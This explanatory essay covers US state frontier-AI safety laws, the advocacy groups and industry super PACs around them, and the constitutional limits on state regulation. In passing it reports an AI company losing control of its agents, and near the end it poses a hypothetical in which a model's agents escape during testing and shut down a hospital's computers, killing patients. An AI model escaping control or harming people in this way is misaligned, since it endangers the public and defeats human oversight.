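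The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group founded by Paul Christiano, had advised Wiener on the outline, and Christiano endorsed it in the release. People from the safety community therefore shaped the bill from the beginning, even if their lobbying organizations did not.

In September 2023 advocates had not yet lost in Washington, so their turn to the states also doesn't fit venue shopping as Cairney describes it, in which groups move on after losing. Biden was about to sign his executive order on AI, and senators were proposing licenses for frontier developers. Wiener had also acted before where federal rules were missing, when he wrote California's net neutrality law in 2018.

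Alex Bores, who has a background in computer science, wrote the first draft of New York's RAISE Act in August 2024 and sent it to "all of the major developers" for comment, according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025). He wrote a second draft that December and published the bill in March 2025. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* describes the bill as an attempt to revive ideas from SB 1047. But Bores began drafting before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the veto can't have been his reason for starting.

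The groups had a more independent role after the veto. They kept working on the issue through a second bill, and Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the result as the end of a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener and the sponsors.

The clearest evidence of a plan comes from Republican-led states in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) used public records to follow Encode and the Secure AI Project in three of them:

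- In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same lobbying firm within days of each other in early January. A Republican introduced an AI safety bill on 15 January. By mid-March the groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there.
- In Utah, both groups registered lobbyists in the months before a similar bill appeared. Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of its author, Representative Doug Fiefia, days before he introduced it. Encode also commissioned a poll and cited the results in mass text messages to voters.
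- In Tennessee, both groups again registered lobbyists before Republicans introduced a bill, and they ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

These dates don't prove that the groups had the idea first. Legislators usually need more than two weeks to prepare a bill, so the Nebraska sponsor had probably been discussing it before the lobbyists registered. The Secure AI Project says it gets a lot of "inbound interest" from elected officials. Still, it is hard to believe that Republicans in three states independently approached the same two groups for such similar bills in one legislative season. By then the groups were choosing where to pursue legislation, after Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty and Congress had twice tried to block state laws.

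The legislators do more than sponsor the groups' bills. In September 2026, Senator Scott Wiener, Bores and Didech proposed a safety pact that goes well beyond their own laws. According to Wiener's office, it would slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up.

### Criticism from within the safety movement

Some people who want AI safety laws think the state campaign has achieved too little. Moses points out that no current law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Even SB 1047 was modest by the movement's standards. Calvin acknowledged that many people in the movement wanted licensing, strict liability or government testing. SB 53 required even less, and its sponsors kept supporting it after late amendments removed its audit requirement.

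The interviewer on *80,000 Hours* asked Calvin whether a campaign like this uses up limited political support on a bill that might soon look wrong. He thought it was more like a muscle that grows with use. SB 1047 had brought in allies, such as SEIU, that advocates could call on again. He also mentioned that a much simpler Wiener bill, which made car break-ins easier to prosecute, took at least three attempts to pass.

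Later events partly support Calvin. Illinois required the audits that California had dropped, and Newsom's officials have since recommended stronger powers than those in the bill he vetoed. But OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July 2026 probably did more to change minds in Sacramento than the coalition built in 2024. Calvin also admitted that the fight had strengthened the other side.

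State work seems to involve too few people to justify another concern, that it draws people and money away from Congress, which could do far more. Moses cites an estimate that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California.

It is harder to judge whether donors moved their money from federal to state advocacy. The Center for AI Policy worked to persuade Congress to pass strong safety laws. Its director, Green-Lowe, wrote that traditional donors would not fund it and appealed for money to keep it open, but it then ran out of funds and stopped most of its work. Donors were evidently unwilling to pay for that federal campaign, but there is no sign that they gave the money to state groups instead.

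The most serious charge against the turn to the states is that state laws provoked the fight over preemption, which may have made a federal law harder to pass. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, instead blamed the people pursuing preemption. His group, the Alliance for Secure AI, lobbies at the state and federal levels.

The timing weakens the argument that the advocates' work in the states provoked the push for federal preemption. When the House passed its ban on state AI laws in May 2025, no state had yet enacted a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and the great majority of the laws the ban would have blocked had nothing to do with these groups. Congress would probably have faced the same demand from companies for federal protection without SB 1047, though the bill may well have alarmed them into seeking it.

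Encode had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members to support SB 1047, some of whom dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk. In a response to the veto quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the policy writer Dean Ball worried that with such allies, AI safety would become "just another generic left-wing cause." It hasn't so far. Encode and the Secure AI Project went on to work with Republicans in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and the September 2026 letter has signatories as different as Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies.

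### A funded network?

Opponents describe the state bills as the product of a network funded by a few rich donors. Pirate Wires emphasizes Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety. The Washington Examiner makes the argument partisan, presenting Encode and the Secure AI Project as left-wing groups that are dividing Republican states from the Trump administration. It notes that Omidyar and Moskovitz give to liberal causes and that several of Encode's staff have worked for Democrats.

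Much of this is accurate, and the groups do not hide their role. They register their lobbyists, and legislative committees publish the sponsors' names. Encode replied that it is nonpartisan and works with both parties, and it has promoted Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn. The Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators of both parties and that the public overwhelmingly wanted such laws. Polls can't fully settle whether the public does, especially polls the groups commission themselves.

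The network also has less power than its critics suggest. None of the bills in the three Republican-led states had become law by July 2026, despite the lobbyists, polls and text messages. The groups succeeded in California and New York, where a legislator in each state had already taken up the issue.

The critics' best point is that the Secure AI Project does not disclose who funds it, even though it co-sponsored a law that makes AI companies publish how they manage risk. Its leader spent years at Open Philanthropy. That doesn't show that the foundation funds the project, but voters in Nebraska or Tennessee have no easy way to find out whether it does.

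## Industry election spending against state safety legislators

In August 2025, as advocates prepared to take AI safety bills to more states, technology investors launched a network of political committees to elect candidates who favored lighter regulation. The network spent $8.2 million to keep Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, out of Congress, and he lost. There is much less evidence that the money changed what state legislatures did.

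### How a super PAC makes an example of someone

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. But allied nonprofits can run ads about named candidates without disclosing their donors, according to NOTUS, as long as the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat."

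The AI committees copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes that strategy as building a huge war chest, punishing candidates who favor regulation the industry opposes, and spending on allies in both parties. The crypto super PAC Fairshake claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024.

A defeat like Brown's can influence politicians whom nobody has attacked. Suppose 100 state legislators are considering bills that an industry dislikes. The industry can't spend $8 million against each of them, but it doesn't have to if spending it against one convinces the other 99 that they could be next. This works only if they believe that the spending caused the defeat and that the industry would do it again.

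Super PACs therefore have a reason to exaggerate their success. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Brown returned to the Senate that year, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

### Leading the Future

The largest network of AI super PACs is Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched with $100 million and would support friendly candidates from both parties, in national and state politics, and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. It wants one federal framework that would override stronger state rules. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes the network's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, as saying it was hard to combine protection with innovation "on a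 state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion."

Nearly all the money came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles federal filings, shows that the network's super PACs had raised $80.8 million by early December 2026 and spent $37.6 million on 50 races. Jenkins puts the network at $140 million, which may include pledges or money held by its nonprofit, Build American AI.

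The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Its spending has been hard to trace. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

OpenAI publicly supported the Illinois safety bill, SB 315, while its president, Brockman, was funding a network that seeks to override such laws.

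Voters who saw the network's ads often would not have known that the ads had anything to do with AI. In a Republican primary in Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but did not mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, has collected more than 175 ads from AI-funded committees on both sides. Most do not discuss AI as a campaign issue, Jenkins reported.

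### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Think Big's ads attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that contracts with the federal immigration agency ICE (West Side Spirit's *Race for Congress*). In January, Bores sent the super PAC a cease-and-desist letter alleging that one of these ads was false, but it refused to comply, according to City & State (2026). Another ad said Bores was "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was among Leading the Future's donors.

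Bores's supporters talked about AI much more. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five ads in one commercial break during a candidates' debate were about Bores. In one of the two favorable ads, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC "designed to destroy Alex Bores."

Most of the AI money arrived late. By early June, Think Big had spent $4.2 million against him and Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the rival Public First network, had spent $3 million for him, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. By the vote on 23 June, the first figure had roughly doubled and the second had grown fivefold. The main outside spending was as follows:

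| Committee | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $1.9 million by early June |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | $0.6 million by early June |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | $0.3 million |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

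Trackers disagree about the largest sum. Transformer counts $15.03 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC, while Citation Needed's *Public First* counts $13.2 million.

Bores finished a close second to Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly. Leading the Future's effect on the result is hard to isolate, though it could present the outcome as a win. The AI groups supporting Bores outspent Think Big by about two to one. Lasher was also the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had Bloomberg money behind him, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported. Adding the $10 million of Bloomberg money to Think Big's spending brings the outside money to about $18 million on each side. In a race this close, Think Big's $8.2 million of attacks may still have decided the result.

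The result was not a vote against regulating AI either, because the attack ads were about other subjects and Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign that future candidates would retreat from the issue.

Whether the spending deters other politicians depends less on why voters rejected Bores than on what those politicians concluded from his race. They saw a legislator sponsor a safety law, face an $8 million campaign against him and lose, but also become nationally known and attract about $18 million in support. During the campaign, Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers, according to Newsday (2026). After losing, he said it had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

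### Public First and Anthropic's money

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates stronger AI safeguards. It opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate national protections. Its three super PACs are structured like Leading the Future's, with one for each party and one for both.

The nonprofit Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of this in February and had given $40 million in total by August. Anthropic employees also gave about $3.2 million directly to the super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

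Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, WYSU (2026) reported. Critics suspect that it wants rules that would help its business, and both motives could be real. State disclosure laws cost Anthropic less than they would cost a rival that had published little, but it has supported some laws that require more than it was already doing. Leading the Future's donors have at least as clear a financial interest, because they own or run companies that want fewer rules.

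According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its donations to the nonprofit could not be used on elections. This limits Anthropic's direct role less than it seems to, because donations that pay for the nonprofit's other work free the rest of its budget for campaigns. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, about three-quarters of it from Public First Action. Outsiders can't see whose money that was, because Public First Action does not have to name its donors. The group campaigns for transparency from AI companies, but it discloses less about its own funding than Leading the Future's super PACs, whose largest donors are on record.

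Some of the other money for Bores came from people in the industry. Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives founded in June, says its backers include current and former OpenAI employees. By early June, OpenAI employees had also given $57,500 to Bores's own campaign, while OpenAI's president was financing the ads against him.

### Wiener's race and the November results

Scott Wiener was an equally obvious target, but Leading the Future ran no comparable campaign against him. According to its filings, it spent $8.2 million opposing candidates, essentially all of it against Bores. Leading the Future may have thought Wiener too hard to beat. He won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in November, defeating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Legislators could therefore draw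 opposite lessons in 2026 from Bores's race and from the election of Wiener, who wrote the country's first frontier safety law.

After the New York primary, Leading the Future became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where Republican Darline Graham lost despite about $5 million in support from the network. Her Democratic opponent had called her "Data Center Darline." In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million.

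The network's record looked better earlier in the year. According to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 25 of the 28 candidates the network had backed had won their primaries and one had lost. That record may not reflect the network's influence, since favorites tend to win with or without a super PAC's support.

Industry support could even be a liability. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads about holding technology companies accountable. One ad attacked a North Carolina Republican for receiving AI super PAC support. The project wants Democrats to use this message, and its count includes ads about data centers and billionaires that are unrelated to catastrophic risk. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

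### Meta and the state legislatures

Congressional races affect state safety laws only indirectly, mainly because Congress can preempt them. Meta spent directly on state legislative races. It was prepared to put $65 million into state races through its own super PACs, according to New York Times reporting cited by Jenkins. North County Daily Star's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* reported that Meta moved $20 million into a new California committee in July 2025. Meta and Google also both funded another committee, California Leads.

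Meta's first large electoral test was the Illinois primaries of March 2026. Candidates backed by its committee, Making Our Tomorrow, won only one of four state races, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. Think Big had mixed results in the state's congressional primaries, where it backed Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and Melissa Bean, who won.

The industry's clearest success was in California's legislative races. Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on these races over the year, and almost all the candidates favored by their new super PACs won, according to Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*. California Leads spent $17 million, and Grow California, funded mainly by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, spent $24 million. Technology donors did much worse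 overall in June, when most of their preferred candidates fell short, according to KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results*.

In one Assembly district south of Los Angeles, the labor leader Ada Briceño had the state Democratic Party's endorsement and a lead in her own polls. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million in under eight weeks to attack her and promote another Democrat, Mark Pulido. Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen supplied most of the money. Pulido advanced from the June primary and won in November.

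Briceño had not written an AI safety law, and the donors were choosing among newcomers rather than punishing a legislator for one. At least nine Democrats with business support will join the legislature. They may affect catastrophic-risk rules more than Bores's defeat does, because the legislature must approve the stronger powers that Newsom's officials recommended in November. But Meta, Airbnb and crypto investors want many things from the state government, and nobody yet knows how the new members will vote on frontier models.

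The Tech Oversight Project found that AI money for state races was concentrated in eight states, which did not include New York. Leading the Future mostly stayed out of state races. Jenkins counted 18 state legislative candidates endorsed by the group, all Republicans and none in California, New York or Illinois.

### Did the spending deter legislators?

If the threat of election spending worked, bills should have stalled, weakened or lost their sponsors after August 2025. Two important bills did weaken. SB 53 lost its audit requirement less than two weeks after Leading the Future launched and about two months after Meta funded its California committee. Governor Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten in December 2025.

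The timing fits the theory, but trade groups were lobbying against SB 53 before the launch, and New York's legislators had already passed their stricter text. Newsom also vetoed SB 1047 before any of these committees existed, so governors did not need pressure from a super PAC to be cautious.

The laws passed in 2026 mostly suggest that the spending did not deter state legislators. Illinois legislators approved yearly audits in May, two months after the AI industry spent heavily on the state's primaries. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill and its sponsors had less reason to fear industry spending against them. Massachusetts is a better test, because companies were divided over the outside testing that its Senate approved a month after Bores lost. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in three days before the vote, and that may have outweighed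 any worry about campaign ads.

Representative Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah stalled, but the known pressure on him came from the White House. He still won his June primary, Axios reported. The main sponsors in California, New York and Illinois also kept working on the subject, and were still jointly proposing their safety pact in September.

This evidence covers legislators who kept sponsoring safety bills, but the spending may have deterred others from introducing any. Nobody appears to have counted the bills that legislators privately abandoned. Deterrence could also take time to appear, since most of the money came after legislatures had begun their 2026 sessions. The effect would be easier to judge after the 2027 sessions, when legislators will have had time to absorb what happened to both Bores and Wiener.

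Even when a super PAC's candidate wins, its spending may not change any votes on AI. Backing a safe incumbent probably doesn't affect who holds the seat, and backing someone who already agrees with the super PAC doesn't change that person's views. Public First spent about $1 million supporting Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who later helped propose a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in place, but she may have held that opinion anyway. Public First and Leading the Future both supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, although Leading the Future favors preemption and Public First cited his apparent opposition to it.

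Leading the Future spent most of its money on Congress but has not obtained the law it wants there. In December 2025, when the network's funding was already public knowledge, Republican leaders abandoned their attempt to preempt state AI laws through the defense bill. By contrast, Congress passed a major crypto law the year after Fairshake's 2024 campaign. One plausible reason for the difference, which Bores gave to Jenkins, is that AI is a "broad issue" that affects nearly everyone, while few voters had strong opinions about crypto. A legislator who defies an unpopular industry may lose some of its money but gain votes.

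## Are states the right place for catastrophic-risk rules?

States wrote most of the American duties on catastrophic risk, but that does not show that they should have. Legislators may take on a job because nobody else will, and then do it badly or lack the legal power to finish it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists three options for who should govern AI: the states, the federal government, or both. Many arguments for federal rules are compatible with "both," because they give no reason to stop states from adding their own.

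### The case for Washington

People who want Washington to make these rules rely mainly on four premises:

1. The harm crosses state lines.
2. The necessary expertise and secrets are federal.
3. One state should not govern the nation's developers.
4. Differing state rules cost more than they protect.

Few people dispute that the harm crosses state lines, since an epidemic that began in one state would soon reach others. This also gives each state a reason to do too little, because a state that restricts its developers bears much of the economic cost while most of the people it protects live elsewhere. That supports setting a national minimum, but not stopping a state that wants to do more. Congress has let states go further on some dangers but not others. New Jersey passed a law on chemical disasters after the 1984 Bhopal gas leak, and when Congress ordered national rules in 1990, it let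 states keep stricter ones. For nuclear reactors, Congress reserved radiation safety to federal regulators.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues in detail that the relevant expertise is federal. The federal government has far more money and staff for complex regulation than any state, and only it can realistically run high-stakes national security projects. Because expertise takes years to build, Bullock wants Congress to start now. His example is Illinois's audits, where AI companies will pay their own auditors and the act gives state officials no explicit power to write detailed rules. He therefore expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum requirements.

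But much of this federal capacity is still only potential. CAISI has a small budget, and Bullock himself doubts that Commerce Secretary Lutnick would make the work a priority. Many state duties also require no classified information. For example, an auditor can use a company's records to check whether it ran the tests it promised. But state officials would struggle to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

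Developers can't train a separate model for each state, so one state's rules on training affect everyone. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas objects to this on democratic grounds. In *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that state legislators who try to protect the whole country disenfranchise millions of people who had no vote in choosing them.

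The best reply is that every state has members in Congress, which can override California at any time. Until Congress does, Texans have no vote on a San Francisco company's safety policy either. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, also appeals to self-government, but to defend state laws. She called the June 2026 House draft "illegitimate as a democratic matter" because it would preempt them, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against preemption that month. But a Congress too gridlocked to pass anything is a weak check on California, so supporters of state laws can't easily cite gridlock as the reason for states to act and also rely on Congress to correct the states' mistakes.

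Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state laws divert startups' money and staff from their products. They add that assessing catastrophic harms could distract small developers from routine safety problems that affect more people. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders fund Leading the Future. Their argument applies poorly to the frontier laws, because the three statutes are nearly identical and fall mainly on very large companies. It would be stronger if states began to require different tests or safeguards for the same model.

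### The case for the states

The arguments for state rules also rest on four premises:

1. States act when Congress does not.
2. They can try different rules.
3. Their statutes outlast executive orders.
4. Developers are within their jurisdiction.

States don't need an invitation from Congress to regulate, because they have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety. Frazier objected before the House Judiciary Committee that federal silence on a national issue does not invite states to act. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes the usual sequence, in which states regulate a new technology first, courts review particular laws, and Congress sets a national standard if one becomes necessary. A better objection is that a state that acts early may pass a weak law that other states copy. New York and Illinois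 copied most of California's text, but New York added a regulator that can write rules, and Illinois added audits.

The California Attorney General, in a letter to Congress, called states "laboratories of democracy," a common phrase for their freedom to experiment with policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also calls for states to pioneer new policies while working toward harmonized rules. These aims conflict, since states learn little from an experiment if they all pass the same law. Laws meant to prevent catastrophes are also hard to test. If neither California nor Illinois has a disaster in the next five years, nobody will know which law worked better. States can compare other results, such as how often auditors find that a company broke its promises, and Illinois will have the first such evidence.

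State laws survive a change of administration, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, which gives them an advantage over executive orders such as Biden's. A federal statute would have the same advantage, so durability is an argument for legislation in general rather than for state legislation.

State laws are also vulnerable when the state no longer wants to defend them. Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, had lost the support of the governor who signed it. xAI sued to block the act in April 2026, and the federal Justice Department joined the case two weeks later (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Colorado's Attorney General agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked enforcement three days later. Legislators then replaced the act with a milder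 one.

Of the premises in this debate, jurisdiction varies most from state to state. California can subpoena and fine developers with headquarters there, but Ohio has much less power over a company that neither operates nor sells anything in the state. The Constitution also limits state rules, and its limits on a duty to disclose differ from those on a duty of care.

### Laws that reach into other states

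The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even when Congress has not acted. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, and most of that pork came from other states. The Court upheld the ban. The producers had not claimed that it discriminated against out-of-state businesses, and its effects on farms elsewhere were not enough to make it unconstitutional.

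The lawyers interviewed in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained* describe three ways a state law might still fail:

- It discriminates against businesses from other states.
- It directly regulates what people do in other states, although *Ross* left the strength of this rule unclear.
- It burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits local people. Courts call this *Pike* balancing, after a 1970 case about cantaloupes.

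The frontier laws apply equally to companies from any state, so a challenger would have to rely on one of the other two grounds. Paul Mezzina, one of the lawyers, used a variation on the facts of *Ross* to explain the ban on regulating other states. California may ban the sale of cruelly raised pork, he said, but it would have a serious constitutional problem if it outlawed raising pigs cruelly in Iowa because the meat might later reach California. By the same reasoning, a state law is more likely to survive a challenge if it sets conditions for selling a model to the state's residents than if it tells a company how to train one elsewhere.

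A disclosure duty should usually survive a constitutional challenge. SB 53 doesn't explicitly limit itself to conduct in California, but Allon Kedem, another of the lawyers, noted that courts may interpret such laws narrowly to avoid a constitutional conflict. Writing and publishing documents is also a light burden for a large developer. William Jay, the third lawyer, accepted that filing paperwork might not be a huge obstacle under *Pike*, but he objected to laws that bar a company from releasing a model anywhere until it has filed in one state.

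A duty of care is more open to constitutional challenge because it can force a company to change the model itself. Four of the justices in *Ross* stressed that farmers could keep separate herds for California or stop selling there. An AI company can also leave a state's market, but it can't train fifty versions of a frontier model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues in response that online companies can now locate users and adjust their services by state. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* likewise argues that a law's validity should depend partly on whether companies can do this. A company can vary a chatbot's features by state, but not the model's training or weights that anyone can download.

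Scholars disagree about how seriously the Commerce Clause threatens state AI laws. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) calls the case against the leading state laws "legally meritless." He notes that the Court in *Pike* set safety laws apart as an area where it had long accepted local regulation. He thinks New York's legislators should judge whether their law makes people safer. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that six justices in *Ross* wanted to keep *Pike* balancing. They also cite a 2025 federal appeals court ruling that struck down a Minnesota law controlling the price of insulin sales outside the state. Unlike that law, which set the terms of other states' transactions, SB 53 mostly requires documents.

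Some critics of state regulation seem to accept that this doctrine won't be enough. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) wrote that *Ross* had shifted such disputes from the courts to Congress and the executive branch. In the Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine*, Frazier proposes a separate constitutional test that would have courts strike down state laws that undermine the conditions for a functioning union. Jung points out that even successful lawsuits remove only one law at a time.

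### Compelled disclosure

Transparency laws face a different objection, that they violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a court might apply:

| Standard | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without undue burden |
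| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Disclosure laws usually survive under *Zauderer* and rarely under strict scrutiny, so the choice of standard often decides the case.

xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, is the first test for AI. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, but he applied *Central Hudson* rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* and warned that xAI might still win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The parties and their supporters were due to file briefs through July, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, and no ruling was known by early December.

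Some parts of SB 53 look safer from a First Amendment challenge than others. A model's release date and supported languages are plain facts. A safety framework describes a company's own policy, and the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state may make social media companies disclose their existing policies. The summaries of catastrophic risk are more vulnerable. The same court also blocked a California law that required online businesses to report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law made them give opinions about harmful content. Keeping the summaries confidential may not help, since those businesses would have sent their reports to the Attorney General rather than publishing them.

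California could reply that testing whether a model helps people make a nerve agent measures how the product performs and does not require a company to judge anyone else's speech. But Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, and a risk assessment is often useful because of the developer's judgment.

A duty of care largely avoids this First Amendment problem because it regulates conduct, such as testing a model or protecting its weights. But if it stopped a developer from publishing weights, the developer could argue that the rule restricted its speech, as programmers argued in the 1990s about export controls on encryption software. States therefore face a trade-off between disclosure rules, which are easier to defend under the Commerce Clause, and a duty of care, which is easier to defend under the First Amendment.

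### Foreign affairs and defense

The federal government controls foreign policy and the armed forces, and state laws that interfere with either can fail even if Congress has not expressly preempted them. Even a disclosure requirement can fail for this reason. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it conflicted with the President's agreements with European governments on how to settle claims on those policies.

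No comparable international agreement covers frontier models. If the United States agreed with China to test models confidentially, that agreement might override a state law requiring companies to publish the results. But a President's dislike of state AI laws is not enough to override them.

A duty of care could interfere more directly with federal operations. If a California court ordered a company to stop running a model that the Defense Department was using, federal lawyers would have a strong argument that the state was obstructing national defense. SB 53 is unlikely to cause this conflict because it has no such duty and, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes a late exemption for the federal government's lawful activities.

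### One company, three states

Suppose a San Francisco company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model in a Texas data center, using more than 10^26 operations. Only its own engineers use the model. During a test, the model's agents escape and shut down a hospital's computers in Ohio, and two patients die as a result. Under the laws in force in December 2026, each government could do the following:

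| Government | Before the deaths | After the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| California | Require a safety framework and regular summaries of risk from internal use | Require an incident report; seek fines if the company broke its framework; sue under general law |
| Texas | Enforce general law, but no frontier safety duties | Investigate under general law |
| Ohio | Very little | Hear claims under general law, if its courts have jurisdiction over the company |
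| Washington | Ask for voluntary testing; restrict foreign access through export controls | Investigate under general law; restrict foreign access |

California has the most power because the company is based there and SB 53 covers models used only internally. The company might object that California was regulating training in Texas. Kedem warned that a state may not be able to control conduct elsewhere just because a company has employees in the state. That objection would be serious if California prescribed how to run the data center, but it is much weaker against a duty to describe safety decisions that executives made in San Francisco.

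Texas has the best territorial claim to regulate the training, but it has less reason to do so because it gains from the data center and the deaths happened elsewhere. Its AI law bans developing systems for purposes such as making illegal deepfakes, but the state has not enacted a frontier safety statute. New York could not demand anything under the RAISE Act, even after it takes effect in January 2027, because nobody developed, deployed or operated the model there.

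Ohio had almost no power to prevent the harm it suffered. If it tried to require a safety framework for a model that nobody trained, sold or used in the state, the company could argue that this violated due process. Jay gave the example of Idaho fining a Virginian for eating cheese in England. After the attack, the victims' families could sue for negligence. The company might still argue that Ohio's courts had no authority over it because the agents chose the hospital themselves and the company never directed anything at the state. The families could then sue in California, whose courts can hear claims against a company based there.

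This gap is a better argument for federal rules than the burden of a patchwork of state laws. Congress could require the same precautions in all fifty states, so Ohioans would not have to depend on California. Federal agencies can also test models against classified knowledge of weapons, use export controls to bar foreigners from using the models, and negotiate with other governments. No state can do these things alone. But the federal testing is voluntary and would probably have missed this model, which was not nearing release.

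### Should Congress block state laws first?

Some opponents of state regulation want to limit it whether or not Congress adds new duties. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* calls for a national framework that would stop states from importing "European-style" regulation. Perault and Ramaswamy would have states police harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, and leave the national market to Congress. They think Congress's failure to act does not give states the right to act in its place. Frazier thinks experiments may work better in companies than in state legislatures. He suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which companies release products under flexible rules and share information with officials.

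Frazier concedes that private governance tends to work only in competitive markets. Even in those markets, it may not work for catastrophic risk, because a company can lose no more than it owns, however many people its model harms. A rival that spends less on safety could also release its models sooner.

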